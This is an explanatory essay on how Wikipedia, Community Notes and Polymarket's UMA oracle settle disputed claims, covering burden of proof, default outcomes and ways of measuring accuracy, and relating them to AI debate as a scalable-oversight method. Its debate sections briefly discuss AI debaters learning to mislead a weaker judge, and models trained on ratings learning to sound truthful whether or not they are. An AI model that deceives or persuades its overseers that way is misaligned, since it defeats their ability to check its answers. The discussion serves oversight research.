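# Judging disputed claims at scale: evidence from Wikipedia, Community Notes and similar systems, and its bearing on AI debate

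## How crowds settle disputes, and what AI debate has in common with them

Several large online platforms settle disputed claims by having members of the public argue, rate or vote under fixed rules. Volunteers on Wikipedia argue over what an article should contain. Users of the social network X write short corrections to other people's posts, called Community Notes, and rate one another's notes. On Polymarket, where people bet cryptocurrency on news events, holders of a digital token vote when bettors cannot agree on what happened. Debate, a method that AI safety researchers have proposed for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers, works similarly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. The crowds have been settling real disputes in public for years and debate has a much thinner record, so the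 crowds could be a useful source of evidence about debate. Whether that evidence applies depends a good deal on procedural rules that participants rarely notice.

### One claim, three procedures

On June 24, 2025, the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who usually wore military clothing even at formal events, came to a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket and trousers. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, the two pieces appeared to share a fabric but had a less traditional shape than Western tailoring. The press disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit, sometimes within one article. A BBC headline used the words "black suit", but the text beneath it described a jacket, trousers and shirt. Polymarket Guide's *The NATO Dispute*, an unsigned history, lists Politico and PBS as credible outlets that called the outfit a suit, and quotes Reuters and the New York Times writing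 only of a suit-style jacket or a suit jacket. However, The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* counts Reuters among the outlets that called it a suit.

The claim reached Wikipedia when someone added a photograph of Zelenskyy in a black suit to the article "Suit". Polymarket Guide's *The Narrative Escalates* records that someone else removed it within minutes, which editors call a revert. An editor who wanted the photograph back would normally make the case on the talk page, the discussion page attached to the article. If that failed, the editor could file a request for comment, which invites the wider community to join in. *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, explains that any neutral editor who stayed out of the discussion may act as its closer, who reads it through and summarizes the outcome.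 Some requests need no closer because nearly everyone agrees. A bot takes the notice down after 30 days, whether or not anyone has reached a decision. Under Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, closers weigh each argument by its strength in light of the site's existing policies, and the number of editors on each side plays only a part.

On X the same claim appeared as a post. A community-run Polymarket account wrote, "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night," as quoted in 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. A Community Notes contributor who thought this misleading could write a note and cite a source, and other contributors would then rate the note as helpful or not. Ordinary readers don't see the note at this stage. *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, the team that built the system, explains that an algorithm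 looks for notes that people with a history of disagreeing both find helpful. This kind of scoring is called bridging. If a note passes, it appears under the post, and if none does, the post stands alone. Contributors wrote about Zelenskyy's clothes on other occasions. Birdwatch Archive (2025), a collection of notes that keeps the program's original name, has one from March 2025 whose author insisted that he "routinely wears suits" and linked to a 2021 newspaper story as proof. In another, which the archive dates to August 18, 2025, the author wrote that he had worn a suit to meet President Trump that day.

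Polymarket's contract "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" opened on May 22 and drew more than $160 million in bets, by 404 Media's count. The outcome depended on whether a consensus of credible reporting confirmed that he had worn one. To settle such a contract, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond. Anyone may then dispute the proposal within a short window by risking their own money. If nobody does, the proposal stands. Otherwise, Polymarket hands the question to UMA, a separate blockchain service whose token holders vote on it, as DL News reports. Engineers call this arrangement an optimistic oracle because it supplies facts to a blockchain and presumes a proposal true until someone objects.

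Bettors proposed "Yes" on June 25 and again on June 30, and challengers quickly disputed both proposals. In the first vote, according to Polymarket Guide's *The Final Vote*, over 93% of the votes went to "No Suit Yet". This left the question open, because a proposal made before a contract's deadline cannot produce a final "No". The second proposal, made minutes before midnight on the last day, forced another vote in July, and the contract eventually settled as "No". Polymarket still works this way. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported on another contract in which challengers had disputed two "Yes" proposals.

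Everyone in this dispute had enough evidence, including the photographs, but they disagreed about what counts as a suit and how many newspapers make a consensus. The judge in an AI debate is in a worse position, because they either cannot see the evidence or could not make sense of it.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or rank a model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers that score well. This assumes that the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A rater who does not understand the science has no good way to tell whether the report is correct or how to improve it. *Debate Helps Supervise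 Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that if raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, training will teach the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Scalable oversight methods are meant to address this problem by letting weaker judges supervise AI systems on questions the judges could not answer alone.

A judge cannot always check an answer directly, because the judge may lack the training to follow it or the supporting material may be too long for anyone to read. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help, since the explanation comes from the same source the judge has reason to doubt. Spot checks catch false statements but are poor at catching omissions, and an answer made up entirely of true statements can still mislead by leaving out one important fact.

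Michael and colleagues reproduced this predicament with science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so a full round of argument revealed at most about 1.8% of the text. This gap in knowledge was artificial, because the judge could have closed it by reading the story if the rules had allowed it. A person supervising a much more capable AI system might not be able to close the gap at all.

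Debate is meant to get around the gap by giving the judge a second expert with a reason to find fault with the first. Two equally capable debaters defend competing answers to a question. In the version Michael and colleagues used, each debater is randomly assigned an answer, both write opening statements without seeing the other's, and they then take turns. Between rounds, the judge can question the debaters or tell one of them that a point needs more support. The judge also states how probable each answer now looks and decides when to stop.

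A debater's reward then depends on the judge's final probabilities. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters were mostly people standing in for future AI systems, gave each debater the score log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability the judge assigned to that debater's answer. If the judge stops at 80% to 20%, the winner scores about −0.32 and the loser about −2.32. They scored the judge similarly, using the probability given to the correct answer, but subtracted 0.05 for each extra round to discourage long debates. When developers train AI debaters, a reward of this general kind replaces the leaderboard. The system that persuades the judge gets the higher reward, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did.

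One worry about debate is that it could produce good liars. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei gave a reply in a 2018 paper. As Michael and colleagues summarise it, debate favours honesty so long as it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater who expects the opponent to expose a false claim does better not to make it. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* answered the same worry by also pointing to the opposing debater, and added that the judge can refuse to credit anyone who breaks the rules of engagement. Neither reply shows that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which is an empirical question whose answer may well vary by subject. The answer also depends on the rules, because the opponent needs a chance to refute the lie and the judge needs to know what to do if no refutation comes.

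To find out whether the second expert helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. A judge who ignored the adviser and guessed would be right half the time, as in a debate between two answers. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's space so that judges had as much to read per round as in debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the judge doesn't know whether the expert is honest and nobody contradicts it. It is harsher than ordinary use, since a real model may be right well over half the time.

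A Wikipedia closer may know nothing about tailoring, and a UMA token holder may never have heard of the contract before the dispute. Like the judge in an AI debate, both must decide from what other people, some with a stake in the result, have chosen to bring up. An important difference is that a debate's designer supplies the objector, while on Wikipedia or Polymarket an objection appears only if somebody notices the claim and takes the trouble to contest it.

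### Burden of proof, silence and reviewers

Anyone designing such a procedure must decide who has to prove what, how to treat a claim nobody answers, and who judges. The first of these, the burden of proof, is easy to confuse with two related ideas, and a courtroom example helps to tell them apart.

Suppose an American prosecutor charges a man with burglary. The prosecutor carries the burden of proof, so the man would go free if neither lawyer presented any evidence. The standard of proof is how strong the prosecutor's case has to be, which here means strong enough to leave no reasonable doubt. If the householder sues the same man for the value of the stolen silver, the householder carries the burden but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The same evidence can therefore fail in the criminal case and succeed in the civil one. The default outcome is what happens when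 the process ends without a decision. If the jurors in the criminal trial cannot agree, the judge declares a mistrial, which leaves the man neither convicted nor acquitted, and the prosecutor may try him again.

All of this has counterparts online. Wikipedia's verifiability policy puts the burden on the editor who adds or restores material, and the standard is an inline citation to a reliable source that directly supports it. A request for comment that expires without anyone closing it is more like a mistrial. On Community Notes the burden falls on the note, and the standard has changed. Baxter and colleagues recall that in the early pilot a note needed 84% of its raters to find it helpful, before the team replaced that threshold with bridging. Burden and default are hard for an outsider to tell apart here, because the post appears without a note whether raters rejected the note or too few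 people rated it. UMA's voters can choose "Unknown / 50-50" for questions they think unanswerable, and one of the largest voting groups announced that it would do so in the suit dispute but soon went back to "No".

The burden of proof probably did more to settle that dispute than any fact about the jacket. The "Yes" side needed a consensus and the press was split, so "Yes" lost. If the contract had paid "Yes" unless credible outlets agreed that Zelenskyy had *not* worn a suit, the same articles would have pointed to the opposite result.

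The systems differ even more in how they treat silence. Polymarket accepts a proposal as true if nobody challenges it, as blocmates' *Polymarket's UMA Oracle Drama Erupts Over Zelensky’s Jacket* explains. An edit that nobody reverts likewise stays on Wikipedia, though there is no fixed window after which it is safe. On Community Notes, by contrast, a note that nobody rates never appears. Which rule is sensible depends on whether people looked and found nothing wrong or never looked. In a debate the opponent is always present, but cannot answer everything in 750 characters a turn, the limit Michael and colleagues set. The judge has to decide whether the opponent conceded an unanswered point or ran out of space. The problem is worse in recursive forms of debate, where the debaters break an argument into parts and pursue only some of them.

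Reviewer structure covers who judges, how they become judges, and how the procedure combines their judgments. On Wikipedia, interested editors argue and one person interprets the result. Community Notes uses many anonymous raters and a formula that combines their ratings. Its contributors originally signed their notes, but were uneasy about attaching their names to, say, a president's post. UMA weights votes by tokens, so a large holder outweighs a small one, and Polymarket Guide cites reporting in *WIRED* that a few large holders control a great many tokens. Whoever interprets the question also has power. On July 1, with the second vote about to begin, Polymarket posted a clarification that credible reporting had not confirmed a suit, and one participant objected that the company had no authority over the criteria. In a debate experiment, the researchers settle all this in advance. They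 can appoint one judge or several, use a person or a weaker AI model, and tell the judge which side has to prove its case.

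## What it means for a ruling to be accurate

A ruling is the decision a system reaches on a disputed claim, and it is accurate only if it is true. It can succeed in other ways, by ending the dispute, winning the participants' agreement, or lasting for years without anyone overturning it. Truth is much harder to observe than the rest, so researchers often measure something easier and report the result as accuracy.

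### Closed, agreed, lasting and true

Suppose two Wikipedia editors disagree about when a small-town bridge opened. It opened in 1913, but one editor has written 1911, and the other gets tired of arguing and leaves. The dispute ends with the article wrong. Now suppose the second editor stays, and they look up an anniversary piece in the local newspaper, which has misprinted the date as 1911. They agree and have the citation that Wikipedia's policy requires, but the article is still wrong. Since few people read about the bridge, the date could stand for ten years without anyone checking it.

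In real disputes, too, reaching a decision, getting people to agree and being accurate are separate things. Polymarket's suit contract settled as "No", which determined who got paid but brought the newspapers no closer to agreement about the outfit. A Wikipedia request for comment can lapse without a decision. On Community Notes, raters judge whether a note is helpful, and the reasons they can tick include good sources, clear writing and neutral language (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025, *Community Notes*). People who disagree about politics could easily agree that a clear and polite note is helpful even when it contains a mistake.

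True rulings do not always last, either. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed by mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes received a surge of new ratings once they were displayed. Contributors whose views resembled the note author's rated the note more favourably than before, while those with opposing views rated it more harshly. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear. Accurate notes can be lost this way, so a note's removal is weak evidence that it was false. Its survival is also weak evidence that it was true, because it may have lasted only because few people who would object saw it.

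### Four yardsticks

The most direct way to check a ruling is to have experts examine it. A team led by John Ayers at the University of California San Diego did this for Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. The team identified 657 such notes among 45,783 from the program's first year, according to a university press release, Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. They drew a random sample of 205, and the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

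The reviewers judged 97.5% of the 205 sampled notes entirely accurate (about 200 notes), 2% partially accurate because they addressed conclusions that scientists still debate (four notes), and 0.5% inaccurate (one note). Before resolving their differences, the reviewers agreed about accuracy in 96% of cases. With a sample this small, sampling error alone means the true share of entirely accurate notes could be anywhere from about 94% to 99%, which is still high.

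This is good evidence that notes on COVID-19 vaccines were accurate in 2023, but much weaker evidence about notes on other subjects. Vaccines have a large scientific literature, and 49% of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies. A contributor writing about breaking news or a politician's motives would often have nothing comparable to cite.

The audit also could not measure how many misleading vaccine posts on X had no note on display, because the team sampled only posts that had one. Two of the researchers acknowledged part of this limitation in the Qualcomm Institute release. Nimit Desai said that notes typically addressed obvious misinformation, and Davey Smith said that only a fraction of posts with vaccine misinformation currently got one.

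Researchers have been checking Wikipedia against expert references for longer. Stewart and colleagues cite four studies, published between 2005 and 2014, as finding it generally comparable to other encyclopaedias and reference works, though many studies of its accuracy also noted glaring omissions. Volunteers have kept editing Wikipedia since then, so these results describe an older version of it. They also concern whole articles, and editors probably never argued about most of the sentences in them. An article can be as reliable overall as its counterpart in another encyclopaedia and still be wrong on a point that editors disputed.

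Expert audits are slow, so many researchers instead compare the crowd's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a literature review by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), reports substantial agreement between Community Notes contributors and professionals, citing a 2022 study from the program's early years. It also describes a comparison of notes with "snoping", in which users reply to a post with a fact-check. Notes and these replies rarely addressed the same post, but usually agreed when they did.

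However, high agreement is easier to reach than it looks, because professional fact-checkers mostly publish verdicts on false claims. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, analysed about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations and found that only 8% rated the claim true. They also found that 19.6% of all Community Notes ever written argue that a post is *not* misleading, while the rest flag it. If every fact-checker's verdict other than "true" counts as a finding against the claim, then fact-checkers and note writers who gave verdicts at random in these proportions would agree about 75% of the time (0.92 × 0.804 + 0.08 × 0.196). An agreement rate of 85% would therefore be only about 10 percentage points better than chance.

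Community Notes contributors and professional fact-checkers don't work independently either. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2025) found that at least 5% of English-language notes link to a professional fact-check, rising to 7% among notes rated helpful. When one of these notes agrees with the professionals, its writer may have copied their verdict.

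Fact-checkers also disagree with one another. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which three hired professionals rated 188 posts and agreed only 59.3% of the time. A crowd that agreed with one of them 60% of the time would be doing about as well as another professional, but that figure wouldn't show how often the crowd was right. It is fairer to compare the crowd's agreement with professionals to the professionals' agreement among themselves. Allen and colleagues did this in a 2021 experiment described in a Tech Policy Press piece. They found that small, politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans, who had read only each article's headline and lead sentence, agreed with professionals about as much as the professionals agreed with one another. The piece's writers had run their own study and found reasons for doubt.

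Another approach is to ask a random sample of the public. Contributors who rate a note have usually seen the post in their own feeds, so many already have opinions about its subject. X therefore also shows some notes to randomly chosen users and labels their ratings separately in its public data. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) used these ratings to test an alternative publication rule, which would display a note once its ratings were, roughly, at least as strong as those behind five notes that X had displayed before. The sampled ratings were 85.8% favourable for notes that only the new rule would have displayed and 86.5% favourable for notes that only X's own rule displayed, a difference small enough to be noise.

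Picking raters at random removes some of the bias. But a random user probably knows little about the subject and is still rating helpfulness, so a confident, well-written mistake could get a high rating.

The easiest way to measure accuracy is to check rulings against the system's own final decisions, but this is circular. Laprevotte also compared the new rule with X's past decisions. The rule would have displayed 105,019 notes, including 35,945 that X had left out. If X's decisions defined accuracy, about a third of the notes the rule displayed would count as errors. Yet the sampled public liked those notes about as much as the ones that only X had chosen.

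Others have relied on this measure more heavily. The think tank R Street scored notes by "Verdict Success Rate", or how often a note wins after a full review. That rate is a reasonable measure of how well an author pleases the raters. *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark for misinformation detection, takes its truth labels from displayed notes and forbids label checkers to override a note with outside knowledge. An AI model that scores well on such a test, or that agrees with most oracle votes, has learned to predict the system, including its mistakes. X gives its contributors a similar incentive. Their standing rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't, as Mohammadi and colleagues explain.

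### Precision and coverage

Even with a perfect way to tell whether a ruling is correct, researchers would have to choose which cases to count. Suppose users post 1,000 misleading claims and a system attaches corrections to 90 of them. Experts find that 88 of the corrections are right and two contain errors of their own, although the posts they correct are misleading. Precision, the share of issued rulings that are correct, is 88/90, or about 98%. Coverage, the share of cases deserving a ruling that get one, is 90/1,000, or 9%. An audit of only the displayed corrections would measure precision but leave out the 910 posts that received no correction.

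These numbers are invented, but the coverage is close to what researchers have found. In November 2024, the nonprofit Science Feedback looked up 894 posts that European fact-checkers had identified as misinformation. It found that 86 of them, or 9.6%, carried a note (*Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed*). Excluding the 174 posts that were no longer accessible would raise the figure to about 12%. The research group ISD found visible notes on 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024. For posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, Indicator put coverage at 20.5% on X and 3.0% on Instagram, where Meta runs a newer program.

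Nobody has a complete list of misleading posts, so each of these figures measures coverage of a partial list. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and they may pass over posts that contributors would correct. But differences in which posts the two groups look at cannot explain all of the poor coverage, because contributors had often already written the missing correction. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections, and Fortune (2024) reports that on 209 of them, or 74%, X was not displaying an accurate note that contributors had proposed.

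Wack and Warren's data allow a rough estimate of both precision and coverage. They gathered posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify in early 2026, and used Grok's verdicts as the standard. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and on 1.6% of those it judged true. Grok judged 19,042 posts either true or false, in nearly equal numbers, so about 650 of the roughly 800 posts with notes were ones it judged false. That gives a precision of around 80% and a coverage of 7%.

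Much of the gap between this 80% and the 97.5% in the vaccine audit probably comes from the standard used to judge the notes. When Wack and Warren had a second AI system, Perplexity, judge a sample of the same kind of post, its judgments differed from about a fifth of Grok's "false" verdicts. Over a third of the notes on posts that Grok judged true dealt with framing, context or side details without disputing the main claim. Notes that were right every time would still score only 80% if Grok had wrongly judged a fifth of the posts they corrected to be true.

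A system can raise its precision by ruling only on easy cases, and Community Notes seems to do this, intentionally or not. *Patterns in Fact-Checking for Community Notes on Xitter* (Bruns, 2026), a conference report, summarises a talk in which Morgan Wack said that claims that are easy to check are more likely to receive a note. Only 4.6% of claims that were both plausible and hard to check received one. Wikipedia's insistence on written sources has a similar drawback. Stewart and colleagues point out that it excludes oral testimony, including Indigenous knowledge passed on by word of mouth, even when the testimony is true.

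### Why precision is not enough for debate

A social network may reasonably accept low coverage in return for high precision, because a wrong correction is embarrassing, while a post without a note leaves readers' beliefs mostly unchanged. Still, labelling only some posts can affect how readers judge the rest. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings.

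AI debate is meant for questions the overseer cannot settle alone, which leaves less room to choose which cases to rule on. If the judge must rule on every question, the relevant measure is accuracy across all of them, including the hard ones that a crowd would have left undecided.

Suppose a judge rules on 1,000 debates, each between two possible answers. The judge gets 88 of the 90 easiest questions right and can only guess at the other 910. Guessing yields about 455 more correct rulings, for a total of about 543, or 54%, which is little better than chance. Someone who looked only at the easy questions would report 98% accuracy, as in the example of the misleading posts.

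A designer could let the judge decline to answer, but this has drawbacks. Under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, a judge who cannot decide and assigns each answer a probability of 50% gives both debaters a score of log₂(0.5), or −1. Because their scores are equal, training on that question gives neither debater a reason to be honest. If the judge guesses wrong instead, the debater defending the false answer scores higher. Outside training, when the judge declines to rule, somebody still has to decide whether to act on the AI system's answer, and that decision sets a default outcome.

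## Burden of proof and default outcomes on Wikipedia

When editors cannot agree about a sentence, the article still has to include it or leave it out. Wikipedia's volunteers have therefore written rules that set a default outcome for unresolved disputes. The default depends on what is in dispute. When a discussion is deadlocked, editors usually keep an article proposed for deletion but often remove an accusation from a biography. In their spring 2024 wording, two of the rules also required opposite outcomes in one common kind of dispute.

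### Sources, agreement and the fallback

Wikipedia's verifiability policy places the burden of citing a source on whoever adds or restores material, whether or not an earlier removal was sensible. According to Wikipedia's page on verifiability challenges, an editor who is sure that a colleague mistook a true statement for an error and removed it must still supply a citation to restore it. This requirement doesn't apply to material removed in bad faith, such as by vandalism.

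Editors may leave out a well-sourced fact if they decide it is trivial or belongs elsewhere. Under the same policy, people who want to include disputed content must win agreement for it, a second burden that editors call the onus. An editor who removes material has a lighter duty. Once someone has supplied a source they believe in good faith to be sufficient, the editor removing the material must name a specific problem, such as an unreliable source or too much emphasis on the point.

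Agreement on Wikipedia means consensus, which under the site's consensus policy requires neither unanimity nor a majority vote. If a discussion about adding, changing or removing material ends without consensus, the "common result" is to keep the version from before the proposal or the edit that started the dispute.

Wikipedia's deletion policy has a separate default for whole pages. Editors discuss a nominated article for at least seven days, and an administrator deletes it only if there is consensus to delete. If editors don't reach even a rough consensus, the article stays, and anyone who still wants it deleted should wait a reasonable time before nominating it again. Readers cannot tell from the article's text whether editors agreed to keep it or failed to reach a consensus.

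### A sentence with a source and a history

Suppose the article on a town's brass band states that the band was the first in the county to admit women. An editor added the sentence in 2012 and cited a local history. Twelve years later, a second editor deletes it, pointing out that the book's author was the band's secretary. A third editor wants to restore it, and the discussion ends with three people on each side and no one likely to change their mind.

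The sourcing rule doesn't settle the dispute, because the sentence has a citation and the second editor has named a specific problem with it. The onus rule calls for removing the sentence, since the people who want it in the article have failed to win agreement, but the no-consensus rule calls for keeping it, since the version before the disputed edit contained it.

The third editor might reply that a sentence that has survived for twelve years already has consensus. But the consensus policy presumes consensus for an edit only until somebody disputes or reverts it, so the presumption no longer helps the third editor. The word "common" allows for exceptions, and the second editor could argue that the onus rule creates one. The third could answer that the onus rule is meant for new material, although its wording contains no such limit.

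Editors can also disagree about which version came first. If the first editor had added the sentence only three months before the deletion, one side would point to the version just before the deletion, which included the sentence, and the other to the version before the addition, which did not. The consensus policy does not specify how old an addition must be to count as established text.

The conflict largely disappears when the sentence concerns a living person. Suppose it alleged that the band's present conductor had once taken money from the instrument fund. Under Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons, editors must remove contentious material immediately, without waiting for a discussion, if it has no source or a poor one. Even with a better source, a discussion that ends without consensus often leads to removal, however long the sentence has been there. Once an editor has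 removed it in good faith under the policy, anyone who wants to restore it without significant change must first get consensus. If the conductor is not a public figure, editors must also seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that the conductor committed a crime, unless a court has convicted them of it.

The protection extends to whole articles. If a relatively unknown person asks for their biography to be deleted and there is no clear consensus to keep it, the editor who closes the discussion may have it deleted. The usual default without consensus is to keep the article.

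### How sure an editor needs to be

None of these policies states a standard of proof as a number. Decision theory offers a way to work one out from the harm that each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that some action, such as deleting an article, is right. Acting wrongly does harm *L*₁, and wrongly failing to act does harm *L*₂. An editor who acts risks an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *L*₁, and an editor who does nothing risks *p* × *L*₂. Acting is the better choice when

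(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ < *p* × *L*₂, which rearranges to *p* > *L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, the "more likely than not" standard used in civil courts. If acting wrongly is four times as harmful as wrongly waiting, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. An editor who is 75% sure should then wait, because acting has an expected harm of 0.25 × 4 = 1, while waiting has an expected harm of 0.75.

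The deletion default fits this reasoning fairly well. Wikipedia's essay *What "no consensus" means*, which is contributors' advice and not official policy, justifies keeping a page on the grounds that this "preserves all options". If editors keep a bad article, anyone can improve it, merge it into another or nominate it for deletion again. If an administrator deletes a good one, other administrators can restore it, but most of the people who might have argued for it can no longer read it. Wrongly deleting an article is therefore probably the worse mistake, though it is hard to say by how much. The argument is weaker for hoaxes and advertisements, which can mislead readers for as long as they stay up. Administrators may delete the most obvious of these without a discussion.

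Editors have changed their advice on deadlocked appeals against a deletion. In a 2021 copy of the essay, a deadlocked appeal left the page deleted. By 2026 the advice was to restore the page if an administrator had deleted it without a discussion, since the disagreement showed that the deletion was controversial.

Publishing a false accusation against a living person can get them fired, while omitting a true one usually leaves readers only slightly less informed. If the first harm is 20 times the second, publishing does less expected harm than omitting only when the probability that the accusation is true exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. The policy on living people also relaxes as the potential harm fades. It can apply for up to two years after a person dies, and then the ordinary default returns, even if the evidence for the accusation has not changed.

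The same policy covers contentious material whether it is negative, positive or neutral. Harm to the subject is a weaker reason for covering positive and neutral material, since a badly sourced claim that the conductor once won a prize is unlikely to hurt the conductor. A uniform rule may still be worth having, because without one editors would have to argue about whether a claim was harmful before they could remove it.

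Editors may also need better sources for a claim because it seemed unlikely to begin with, whether or not it could cause harm. The verifiability policy requires several high-quality sources for an exceptional claim, meaning one that is surprising or contradicts the prevailing view. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If a claim seemed equally likely to be true or false beforehand, meeting that threshold takes evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. If the claim started with a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, the evidence has to be 4 × 99 = 396 times as likely. A single local history might be enough for the first claim but far from enough for the second, even though the threshold is the same.

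The consensus policy and the essay give defaults for several other kinds of deadlock. They seldom include reasons, but the mistake that each default avoids is usually easy to guess.

| What editors disagree about | What happens without consensus | Mistake the default avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an article | The article stays | Losing a useful article |
| Ordinary article text | The earlier version stays | Disturbing settled text for no good reason |
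| A contentious claim about a living person | The claim often comes out | Harming someone with a falsehood |
| A link to an outside website | The link comes out | Sending readers to a poor site |
| Text that may infringe copyright | The text comes out | Publishing something unlawfully |
| Making an editor an administrator | The editor is not promoted | Giving powers to the wrong person |
| An administrator's block on an editor | The block ends | Excluding someone unfairly |
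| A section of existing policy | The section comes out | Binding editors to a rule they don't support |

Several of these defaults undo the existing state of affairs, but for ordinary article text Wikipedia favours whatever is already there. That default is the hardest to reconcile with a threshold based on harm. Suppose a false sentence about the brass band does four times as much harm as leaving out a true one. The sentence should then appear only if it is more than 80% likely to be true, whether it has been in the article for twelve years or someone proposed it this morning. Under the no-consensus rule, however, the old sentence stays in and the new one stays out. If the evidence and the harms are the same in both cases, one of those results is wrong.

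The sentence's age can reasonably count as evidence in its favour if many knowledgeable people have read it and let it stand, but an article on a brass band may have had few such readers. In a 2020 exchange on Wikipedia's talk page about silence and consensus, an editor complained that people could defend old wording as agreed merely "due to age and neglect".

A better defence is that change itself does some harm. The essay recommends keeping the existing version where practical, for the sake of stability and to prevent edit wars, in which editors repeatedly undo one another's work. Suppose a false sentence does 4 units of harm, a missing true one does 1, and changing the article in either direction does 0.5. An existing sentence should then stay if it is more than 70% likely to be true, since (4 − 0.5)/5 = 0.7, while a new one should go in only above 90%, since (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9. Between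 those two figures, it is right to keep a sentence that is already in the article and leave out one that is not. A sentence below 70%, such as one that is as likely to be false as true, should come out however old it is, but the no-consensus rule has no such lower limit.

Applying any of these thresholds requires a probability, which a talk page doesn't supply. If six out of seven editors support a sentence because they have all read the same newspaper, the sentence isn't therefore 86% likely to be true. A deadlock may also arise because one side has misread the source and won't admit it, so it doesn't mean the chances are even.

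Editors sometimes act on a rough probability for a whole batch of material when checking each item would take too long. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reported that editors had barred text generated by large language models from new and existing articles, with a few exceptions such as suggested refinements to an editor's own writing. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, if an editor has a history of using AI, others may revert a series of that editor's contributions without reviewing them. The editor must be blocked for AI use, inactive or willing to have the work cleaned up, unless there is consensus for removal on a noticeboard. The contributions must also match, in timing and pattern, edits that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone may restore the material, but only after checking it and its sources,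 and they are then responsible for winning agreement for it.

The threshold helps explain why this could be sensible. Suppose 70 of an editor's 100 additions contain errors, and nobody knows which. Each addition then has a 30% chance of being sound. If an unsound addition does four times the harm of a missing sound one, an addition needs an 80% chance of being sound to be worth keeping. Removing all 100 is therefore better than keeping them all, even though 30 sound ones are lost until somebody checks them.

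### Disputes that nobody resolves

Defaults matter because editors often fail to reach a decision. Jane Im of the University of Michigan, Amy Zhang and David Karger of MIT, and Christopher Schilling of the Wikimedia Foundation collected requests for comment made on English Wikipedia between 2011 and 2017. Their published dataset, *rfc.sql*, contains 7,316 of them (Im 2018). According to MIT CSAIL, closers had formally closed about 57%, roughly another 10% ended informally because participants overwhelmingly agreed, and about 33% went stale with nothing resolved.

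The team also interviewed ten of Wikipedia's most frequent closers and, combining the interviews with the data, traced many of the failures to opening statements that were unclear or deliberately slanted. In other cases bickering made the thread too long for anyone to examine properly, or the subject was too obscure to interest outsiders. Zhang added that too few people were willing to close discussions, especially the longer, more difficult and more consequential ones. If so, the third of disputes left to the default is a skewed sample and may include many of the important ones. The causes also have little to do with which side was right, so a question about an obscure subject can go stale just as easily when the existing text is wrong as when it is right.

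Im and colleagues then built a statistical model that used more than 60 features of a discussion, its article and its participants to predict whether a request would be resolved. A week after a discussion began, the model's predictions were 75% accurate. If the test cases had the same mix of outcomes as the full dataset, that is only modestly better than predicting that every request would be resolved, which would have been right about 67% of the time. The length of the discussion and its participants' experience were among the more informative features.

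When a request goes unresolved, the earlier text normally stays, so the editors who preferred it get what they wanted without persuading anyone. The share of these disputes decided by the default may not be exactly a third. It could be lower, because editors may act on a discussion that nobody has closed, and some requests concern policies, where the default may be different. It could also be higher, because a closer can formally close a discussion by finding no consensus, and any such cases would be among the 57%.

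The default also means that editors who want to change the text need agreement, while those content with it only need to prevent agreement. Under the consensus policy, stonewalling and endless filibustering count as disruptive, and editors who persist may face sanctions. But the editor who closes a long discussion may find it hard to tell obstruction from sincere disagreement.

On Wikipedia's talk page on consensus, one editor described large disputes in which one group relied on policy and the other wanted an exception without citing any policy. When these discussions were long or contentious, the editor wrote, the result was "almost always" no consensus, and the exception survived. The editor suggested defaulting to the policy instead. That would remove the reward for stalling to keep an exception, but it would also let people defend an outdated policy by stalling.

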